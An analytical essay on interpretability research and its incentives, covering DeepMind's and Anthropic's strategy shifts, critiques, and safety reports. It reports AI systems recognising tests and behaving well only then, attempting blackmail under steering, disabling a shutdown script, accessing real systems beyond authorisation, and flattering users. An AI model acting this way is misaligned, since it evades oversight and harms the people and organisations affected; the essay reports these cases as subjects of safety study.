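Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known appeal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that outsiders are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. The investment firm SignalFire repeats this line in *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026). Amodei wanted a tool like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive people or seek power, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems this way by 2027. He feared that extremely capable AI might arrive before the tools were ready. The appeal served the interests of Anthropic, which had long invested in interpretability, but Amodei also urged its competitors to do more.

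His argument became more urgent when models began to recognise tests. Researchers had predicted this for years, but according to Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, before 2025 they had seen little more than occasional remarks by models that a question looked like a test. A behavioural test is useful only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. More realistic tests would help, but most of the easy ways to produce them rely on text written by a language model, which models can detect.

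Companies also rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. This evidence may be getting worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding shows that the models were hiding anything, but a monitor that reads activations might detect unwritten reasoning that a text-only monitor will miss.

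### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Nanda and colleagues begin their argument for a new strategy with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, and Nanda opened a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with the same example. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and when it noticed one, it deliberately chose the most ethical action.

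Lindsey's team tried to make the model less aware of being tested. They took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the model's activations on them as a steering direction. In simplified form,

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}$$

where $h_{\text{test}}$ comes from the prompt that suggests a test and $h_{\text{real}}$ from the one that suggests real use. With this direction subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases. One pair of prompts was enough. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had hoped that they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of concept.

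The 8% needs careful reading. The direction might contain more than awareness of being tested:

$$v = v_{\text{awareness}} + v_{\text{other}}$$

If the second part is related to good behaviour, subtracting $v$ could make the model misbehave even if it would never misbehave outside a test. Nanda and colleagues call this an important confounder to check for, though they do not think it explains the result.

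Several steering directions completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it attempt blackmail, one of the kinds of misbehaviour that appeared under steering. So a model may still be aware that it is in a test after steering stops it from saying so, and the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the direction chosen. Researchers cannot solve this by choosing the direction that produces the most misbehaviour, because the rate would then partly reflect their search.

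The tests were also artificial, so 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved for customers. It is clearer that the original 0% was not good evidence of safety. Anthropic reached this conclusion by working with the model's internals, but did not find out how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its decision. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the main result was an application rather than an advance in understanding.

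### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

The team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that it would have made faster progress by testing them on useful tasks from the start.

Under the new strategy, researchers start a project by explaining how it could help artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, turn out well. For work on test awareness, the explanation is that developers will need to know how well aligned future models are. The researchers then pick a more manageable goal, which they call a North Star. In this example, the goal is to stop models from acting differently when tested.

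Future models aren't available to study, so researchers also need a proxy task that they can attempt on a current model and score objectively. For example, they might take a current model that behaves differently in tests and try to suppress the difference. Nanda and colleagues suggest that researchers choose another task if success would not convince them that they had moved closer to the North Star.

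Researchers should then try the easiest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or steering. They should invent something more complicated only when these fail. Nanda and colleagues noticed in themselves and others a strong bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques, and thought it often led to poor decisions.

Their own study of models that resist shutdown shows what this advice can lead to. A model was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did. Examining the internals of such a large model would have taken a lot of resources, so the team first read its chain of thought. The model seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the team added to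 the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and the team ended its investigation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had explained an alarming behaviour without examining any activations, but the explanation did not cover every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could only guess why, because those models' weights are closed.

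The strategy also lets researchers follow their curiosity without a proxy task if they begin somewhere likely to matter for future systems. The team tries to learn within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and expects the researchers to look for a proxy task at the end. Toy models and GPT-2 small may have quirks that larger models do not share, so the team wants a stronger justification for projects on them, although much of the work on circuits started there.

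A proxy task can test an explanation. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued reasonably well, so they suspected that training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack. To test this, they had the base model write the answers while the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, as their explanation predicted.

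### Why the team gave up on complete reverse engineering

Nanda and colleagues describe several obstacles to a near-complete account of a modern language model:

- Networks may represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. It is harder still to untangle when a concept is spread over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a sizeable error. Larger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones missed, but the error shows no sign of disappearing.
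- Networks repair themselves, as GPT-2 small did with its backup heads, so experiments that switch off a component are hard to interpret.
- Models increasingly work through long chains of sampled text, conversations and outside tools, which makes the whole process far more complicated than a prediction of one token.
- Models designed to be readable remain too expensive to compete with the most capable ones.

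The team's earlier successes had come from partial understanding. Its members suspect that some clear structure in networks explains the main features of their behaviour, and that a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. They are willing to leave many of these rules unexplained. Such partial understanding may be enough to explain why a model usually refuses a request, but it is less reassuring if a rare and dangerous behaviour depends on one of the messy rules.

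They regard reverse engineering as one bet among several and do not call for it to stop, but they think the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on something else. This advice depends partly on how soon they expect powerful AI. They want their research to be useful within about ten years and particularly value results that could help within two to five. Someone who expected to have thirty years could reasonably spend more of them on basic science.

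They also warn that proxy tasks, like benchmarks, can give misleading results. A lie detector might do perfectly on a task because the model writes "I should lie now" before every lie, then fail on a model that plans a deception more carefully. They tell researchers to keep looking for such problems in their own tasks, but offer no definite rule for recognising when a task has stopped being a good proxy. Researchers cannot yet check a proxy task against the future models it is meant to represent, whereas Hardt's group could check ImageNet's rankings by building a second dataset.

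### Anthropic's priorities in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking models into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts work together. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models' cognition at other levels of detail.

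One of the team's priorities is to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations, in case developers can no longer rely on its written reasoning. Another is to find the causes of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

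How worrying a model's attack is depends heavily on whether the model believed it was attacking a simulation, and its actions alone may not show what it believed. Lindsey argues that interpretability is well suited to investigating such cases because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Finding the incidents was a separate problem, which Anthropic approached mostly by reading text. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that included one of the four incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for Claude to read. This search found no further cases as serious as the first four. It is hard to imagine researchers analysing circuits on anything like that scale.

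A fifth incident occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given Mythos 5 a challenge that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

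In August, before Anthropic had completed its detailed investigations, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task among the causes. The last two are closer to psychological descriptions than to accounts of the network's circuits. They can still help engineers decide what to change in training, but they don't explain what inside the network produces the motivated reasoning.

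The update's summary still lists basic science on how models think and how they generalize from training to new situations. Anthropic's interpretability team gives examples on its web page. In one project, researchers trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text. In another, they reported an internal "workspace" that holds thoughts absent from the model's output, and in a third, they examined how models represent emotions. These projects describe models more in terms of thoughts and concepts than individual neurons and connections.

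The two companies' changes are similar but not identical. Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful during the research. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Nanda and colleagues think this freer approach works partly because Anthropic's researchers, unlike most outsiders, are among the first to examine each new model and so have a good chance of finding something interesting.

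### Interpretability in safety reports

Companies often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model and how they tested it. Lindsey's team contributed to Anthropic's audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers contributed to the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. They read transcripts from the model's training and found some awareness of being tested and strange expressions of frustration. This work needed only text, whereas Lindsey's team used activations in the Sonnet audit.

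Lindsey cites the 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra as evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative. These results strengthen the case for interpretability, but they do not explain the models' internal mechanisms. Testing what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, or how well a monitor can follow its text, does not require understanding its circuits.

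Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company argues that its models are safe. One of the eight main claims in its chapter on misalignment is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. The assessment could include evidence from the models' internals, but the argument does not require anyone to have explained how the models work.

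Anthropic rates the supporting points less confidently than the claim itself. It says two make misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could weaken the alignment assessment, as well as the lessons from earlier models if they also recognised their tests.

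METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models' misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

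This was a fairly light review based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI will greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

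An assurance based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. Interpretability could supply a different kind of assurance, and Amodei had hoped it would do so by 2027. The October review suggests that companies were still some way from this a few months before 2027. Writing about behavioural evidence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

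### The case for deeper understanding

Critics of the new standard doubt that researchers can choose the most important discoveries in advance. In a comment on Google DeepMind's strategy, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before inventing their theories, trying to predict how those theories would change the world, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. He expects this way of thinking to drive people away from major scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

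Ngo also worries about how the results of practical projects will be used. A method that stops models from acting differently in tests could become part of a process for fixing them, but it might mainly produce better evidence for politicians and company leaders. He would like more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a solution will work.

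Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from smaller improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had helped create the danger, since it had long been a main driver of progress in AI. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected science may produce the most important insights, and their team disagrees internally about how much of it to do. They still expect the field to do too much of it because many researchers enjoy it.

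In the same discussion, Ngo connected the dispute to the history of benchmarks. He suggested that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aim on hold in favour of more legible metrics when it turned to deep learning, especially once deep learning depended on massive scaling. He admitted that such explanations are easy to fit to the past, and that he had not checked one of his explanation's predictions, that researchers avoided deep learning because it gave no insight into cognition. His account resembles Koch and Peterson's but adds no new evidence.

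Others object that a proxy task cannot clear up confused concepts. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026), a writer using the name CarolusRenniusVitellius describes starting with the idea that circuits compete and survive during training, much as organisms do in evolution. The writer came to think that the harder problem was deciding what counts as a circuit, and that researchers need a clearer theory of computation in networks. If so, two teams could both succeed at a practical task without agreeing on what they had found.

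Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability, has defended the ambition to understand precisely how networks process information. It argues that nothing is hidden, because researchers have every weight and activation and only need to learn how to analyze them. The company has a commercial interest in this optimism. Researchers had the same complete access for decades without producing complete explanations, though by the 2020s they had far better tools and far more computing power.

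### Nick Cammarata's essay on readable neurons

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata challenged one of the main reasons for giving up. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped produce as a co-author of the Circuits articles. If he is right, researchers can often study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

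A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detected a V shape common to both, though it had looked like an arbitrary mixture. He also reconsiders a circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He reports that no later part of the network uses that combination, although researchers had assumed that the information was stored there for later layers to recover.

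He blames the confusing final layer of InceptionV1 on problems with its architecture and on weak tools. When he retrained the model with newer design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If lack of space forced a network to combine unrelated concepts, the small versions should have been full of strange mixtures, but they were not.

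Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models gain related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that its functions were unrelated. From early checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable, by the project's most generous measure.

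Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too literally, because they depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations the researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, with a companion paper on language models still to come. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its feed-forward blocks, so 2% to 4% unexplained would be roughly 33,000 to 66,000 neurons.

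Other researchers were less impressed than many readers online. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

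Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. Someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce a decision. Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, his finding would remove only one of the obstacles that Nanda and colleagues describe. Networks would still compensate for the changes that experiments make, and agents would still take long series of actions. But his finding would make the search for mechanisms easier and more promising, which is a good reason to keep some people working on it.

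The essay also attracted commercial interest. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So one of the field's more ambitious claims appealed to the head of a company known for scaling, although his interest isn't evidence that the claim is true.

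### What governments ask for

In 2025, Amodei favored rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability. He did not want governments to force companies to inspect their models' internals, because he thought the methods were too immature for anyone to say what such a law should require.

Legislators have mostly not required this kind of research. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that affect them. A company could probably meet both requirements without tracing circuits inside a model. The Act also requires the most capable general-purpose models to be evaluated, including through adversarial testing. California's 2025 law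 on frontier AI makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but largely leaves the choice of methods to them.

Government plans for research have been more specific. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA with the National Science Foundation and a centre at the Commerce Department. The recommendation did not itself provide money. Interpretability was one topic among several, as it was in the British grants for alignment research. Governments have therefore encouraged research on internals more than they have required it. A developer can comply with these laws while relying mainly on behavioural tests.

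### Using internals without explaining them

Nanda and colleagues separate two questions that people often run together, whether a method uses a model's internals and whether its purpose is to explain behaviour. Examples from their work and earlier research fit the resulting table:

| | To explain behaviour | For another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Tracing the indirect-object circuit | Subtracting awareness of tests; flagging harmful requests with a probe |
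| **Uses only inputs and outputs** | Reading a chain of thought to learn why a model resisted shutdown | Most ordinary machine learning |

The team used to concentrate on the top left of the table. It now accepts any project that uses internals or seeks an explanation, which is every cell except the bottom right. Under this policy, research on internals can grow while research on mechanisms shrinks. If ten people switched from tracing circuits to building probes for monitoring, as many people as before would work with activations, but fewer would be trying to explain what the activations do.

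The announcements from both companies suggest that some such shift has taken place, but neither gives the number of researchers who changed projects. Counting papers would not settle the matter, because researchers use the word "mechanistic" so loosely. A more informative measure would be the number of results that explain a behaviour well enough to predict something new, as the experiment on backtracking did.

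Practical work can also raise new questions for basic research. Subtracting one direction changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests, while other directions suppressed its remarks about testing without the same effect on its behaviour. Explaining the difference would require finding out how the model recognises a test and which later computations use that information. The answer might also help an auditor when the same kind of steering no longer works on a newer model.

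## Did the incentives cause the neglect?

The complaint about benchmarks and scaling is a causal claim, which goes further than observing that few people studied models' internals. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine-learning institutions rewarded gains on benchmarks.
2. Researchers choose topics partly by what brings rewards.
3. Studying a model's internals produces such gains less often than other work does.
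4. So researchers studied internals less, and in different ways, than they would have under other rewards.

The conclusion compares history with something that never happened. If $S$ is the share of machine-learning research that goes into internals, the claimed effect is

$$\text{effect} = S(\text{other rewards}) - S(\text{actual rewards})$$

Historians can roughly estimate the second term, but nobody can observe the first. Even if all three premises are true, they give only the direction of the effect, which could be large or very small.

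### Evidence for the premises

There is direct evidence that the field rewarded benchmark gains. DARPA gave grants to the winners of its contests, and Birhane's group found praise for performance in nearly all of the highly cited papers it examined. The evidence about careers is weaker. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger reports Olah's view that hiring, promotion and tenure depended on conference papers, and that reviewers judged those papers by whether they set a new state of the art or, more rarely, proved a theoretical result. This is one participant's impression, and Hubinger warns that he may have misinterpreted it. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied model internals, so at least one large employer was already paying for such work.

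It is plausible that rewards steer researchers, but most of the evidence is testimony. Olah founded the journal *Distill* because he thought researchers would not switch to interpretability unless they could build careers on it. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, describes a similar problem within interpretability in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker ones. A paper that adopts a stricter test will probably report less impressive results than earlier papers, and Gao says nobody wants to write it.

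Researchers also choose topics because they enjoy them. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda said that he finds the problems in mechanistic interpretability "very pretty" and enjoys getting quick feedback from experiments. A better test of whether incentives caused the neglect would be whether researchers changed topics after the rewards changed. One possible but imperfect case is the interpretability track that ACL opened in 2020, which grew quickly but was at least partly a response to existing interest, since the BlackboxNLP workshop had already attracted a large audience in 2018.

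The evidence on whether studying internals raises scores is mixed. Mosbach and colleagues used an automated measure to assess the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability in their citation network, and found that interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of them. They also examined papers from other areas that drew heavily on the ten most cited interpretability papers, and found that over a third proposed new methods.

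*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists improvements that came from looking inside networks. Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to find a record-setting ImageNet classifier in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models. Researchers also studied the weaknesses of early positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in a text, and designed replacements that helped models handle much longer texts.

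Potts counts much informal analysis as interpretability. By this broad definition, studying internals has often improved performance, which weakens the third premise. Many more people were also studying internals, so there is less neglect to explain. The causal argument works better for interpretability narrowly defined as the search for mechanisms, where there are fewer examples of improvement. But its proponents can't use the narrow definition to show that the work went unrewarded and then the broad one to claim that a whole field suffered.

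A list of successes also doesn't show how often such work succeeds for a given amount of effort. And the third premise could be true partly because of neglect, since a topic that few people study will produce few improvements.

The conclusion rests on inference. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, offers one piece of evidence that researchers studied networks differently. It discusses continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. Some methods make particular weights or neurons specialise in particular tasks, which should also make those parts easier to interpret, but the survey found that researchers had not developed these methods with interpretability in mind. That fits the incentive argument, though the researchers may simply have been interested in forgetting.

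The field that studies model internals is certainly small. In 2025 Goodfire guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, and Nanda spoke of a couple of hundred people. Bad incentives could explain the field's size, but so could the difficulty of the problem or a late start.

### The problem may be too hard

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that more than a decade of effort has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns because researchers are looking for something that may not exist. A modern network is a complex system with a huge number of weakly connected parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise start with higher-level patterns.

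They also argue that a model's behaviour probably can't be compressed into an explanation that a person can easily hold in mind. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, a reduction of more than a billion to one. If so short a text captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. The details that a summary leaves out include the unusual cases where safety problems often arise.

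Research on model internals has a history of failures. In one case, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences and to a different pattern in another. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that were involved in one task. Those components did not perform as well when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were at most part of the explanation of how the model did it.

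The compression argument is convincing against a one-paragraph account of a whole model, but in 2019 Olah expected a full account to be perhaps as long as the source code of the Linux operating system, and understandable piece by piece. Explanations of single behaviours can be much shorter. The copying rule for induction heads takes one sentence and correctly predicts some of a model's mistakes. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, particularly for anyone who wants a guarantee of safety.

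Potts replies that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. Nanda points out that researchers can rerun a network with a single activation changed, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Still, he doesn't expect interpretability, or any other area of safety research, to show with confidence that a model will not deceive people.

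Gao replies that the results are improving. The 2022 circuit for indirect objects used 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier team analysed an existing one. He also accepts that fully understanding networks may be impossible. One commenter on his essay argued that completely answering even one question about a model would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer.

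Poor results are weak evidence of whether interpretability is hard or was neglected, since either would produce them. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that companies and institutes have spent millions of dollars on interpretability, which is a lot for a university department but very little for the AI industry. Both explanations can also be true. A hard problem with few measurable successes is a risky choice for a young researcher who will soon need publications to get a job, so difficulty may hold back research more in a field that rewards frequent, measurable gains.

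Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest, contrary to the usual complaint about incentives, that interpretability gets its attention mainly because Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers like it, rather than because of its track record. They recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the dispute. Representation engineering also works directly on models' internals, so they favor studying internals in a different way rather than abandoning the subject.

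### There may have been too little to explain

Olah theorized that scaling would help interpretability. Very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few variables, are easy to understand. He thought that somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes, while more powerful models have clearer concepts. For example, he considered InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts might be clear but alien to people.

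If he was right, someone examining networks in 2005 would have found less worth studying, and the people chasing ImageNet scores were producing better networks for others to study. But two networks are not much evidence, and Cammarata's later experiments count against part of the theory, because even his small networks contained few muddled concepts.

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on a theory about clear concepts. Researchers could not study how a model recognises a safety test until some models did so. Capable models can also help with the research. Nanda told Wiblin that his most recent group of researchers in the MATS programme was notably more productive than earlier ones, and guessed that language models were the reason.

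This explanation fits the long period before 2012 quite well. It is less convincing for the years just afterwards, when image classifiers were already good enough to be interesting but most work on explaining them focused on saliency maps rather than mechanisms.

### Progress may not have needed understanding

Nanda attributes the neglect to the success of simple methods. He said that the last decade of progress came from taking such methods and adding enormous amounts of data and computing power. This left machine learning with "something of a cultural tendency" to look at a network's outputs and ignore what happens in the middle. On this account, which does not depend on reviewers or hiring committees, people ignored the middle because they could build better models without studying it. Some respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues similarly said that scale and performance were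 all that good language models required.

Technology has often advanced before the theory that explains it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites steam engines, as LeCun did in 2017, and also aeroplanes, which people developed largely by trial and error and by imitating nature. Aerodynamic theory then made better aircraft possible and helped explain how birds fly. These cases show that engineers can make a great deal of progress before they understand what they have built, but they don't suggest that the understanding was unnecessary in the long run.

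The answer also depends on what counts as progress. One respondent to the survey complained that "extrinsic sociological factors" had determined how the field defined usefulness. If researchers measure progress by scores, progress without much understanding shows only that understanding was not needed to raise scores. Understanding might still have been needed to make models reliable, or to know when they were unreliable.

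In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. Potts and Goodfire drew different conclusions from the incident. Potts points out that people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery. He concluded that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety. Goodfire thinks the incident shows why interpretability is needed, because OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was "off" before the release, and better tools might have let them trace that feeling to a cause. Since that benefit is hypothetical and OpenAI fixed the problem without it, this case favours the view that understanding wasn't necessary. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year is a better example for interpretability,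 although it relied on steering rather than an explanation of the mechanism.

### Interpretability may have had too much attention

By 2023 some people in AI safety thought their community was doing too much interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at that year's ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were on interpretability, and that hackathons on it drew 3.12 times as many participants as those on other safety topics. He thought almost anything people hoped to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it. He was less sure that senior researchers were doing too much of it.

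These figures cover only one course and one series of hackathons, and students may have chosen a subject because their teachers emphasised it. Segerie admitted that he had steered too many students towards interpretability himself. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's main argument because the uses of a scientific breakthrough are hard to imagine in advance. But he agreed that the figures suggested junior researchers were giving interpretability too much weight.

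In a later review of his post, Segerie wrote that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that full interpretability now seemed more feasible. He also withdrew his warning that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. But he still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical methods at a practical goal on a realistic task.

Räuker and colleagues called interpretability research "largely unproductive" in 2022. They mostly criticized how people did the research, not how many people did it. They wanted tools that would help engineers find and fix faults, and more benchmarks to test those tools. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly argues that the field lacks good criteria for judging its work more than it lacks new methods. These critics think interpretability had too little of the right kind of measurement,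 which makes it harder to blame the field's problems on measurement in general.

Safety researchers could be over-investing in interpretability even if the wider AI field has neglected it. Nanda thinks interpretability is probably oversubscribed compared with other kinds of safety research, but also that a much larger share of the whole AI field should work on safety, including interpretability.

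Segerie's figures offer weak support for the incentive argument. The students at ARENA were not trying to top a leaderboard, and nearly all of them chose to study internals, as one would expect if benchmark rewards had been holding people back elsewhere. But people who sign up for a safety course already differ from the average machine-learning student, so their choices are a poor guide to what everyone else would have done without those rewards.

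### A comparison with deep learning theory

Deep learning theory tries to explain mathematically why networks learn as well as they do. Theorists submit papers to many of the same conferences as other machine-learning researchers, and their work seldom raises benchmark scores immediately. But safety donors have not prioritized theory as they have interpretability. If benchmark rewards suppress research aimed at understanding, and safety funding offset that effect for interpretability, theory should have remained more neglected than interpretability.

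Simon and colleagues provide some support for this. They write that people have tried for decades to understand deep learning mathematically, yet theory "plays little role" in daily practice and engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. But the difficulty of the problem could also explain this. The 14 researchers, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, say the main obstacle is complexity. They can measure every weight and gradient, but the data, the network and the training procedure interact in ways that are hard to describe simply.

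In other respects theory has done better than the incentive argument would suggest. Simon and colleagues identify five growing bodies of work, including exact solutions for simplified networks and simple laws that predict measurements such as a model's loss. Some of this work has practical uses, such as choosing a large model's training settings by experimenting on a small one. The pursuit of scale also helped theorists. As networks grew and engineers settled on similar methods, the same phenomena began to appear in many systems, which made general laws easier to look for. So a field devoted to understanding survived at conferences focused on benchmarks, and began to make progress, without comparable support from safety donors.

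According to Hubinger's summary, however, a theoretical result was the main alternative to a record score for earning academic credit. Reviewers knew how to judge a proof, but interpretability had no similarly accepted standard for a good explanation of a trained network. The comparison with theory therefore weakens the claim that benchmarks drove out all research aimed at understanding. Benchmarks may still have discouraged research that could offer neither a score nor a theorem.

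The comparison cannot show whether safety money made interpretability grow faster. That would take yearly figures for papers, researchers and grants in both fields, with consistent definitions. Some work also belongs to both fields. Simon and colleagues hope that theory will become the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology, with each helping the other.

### What the timing can test

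The explanations make different predictions about when interpretability should have grown, and some of these can be compared with the record.

| Explanation | When interpretability should grow | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark incentives | After new rewards appear, such as journals, conference tracks and grants | *Distill* came before the Circuits articles, but the BlackboxNLP workshop came before the ACL track |
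| Difficulty | After better methods appear | Work on sparse autoencoders increased rapidly after promising results in 2023 |
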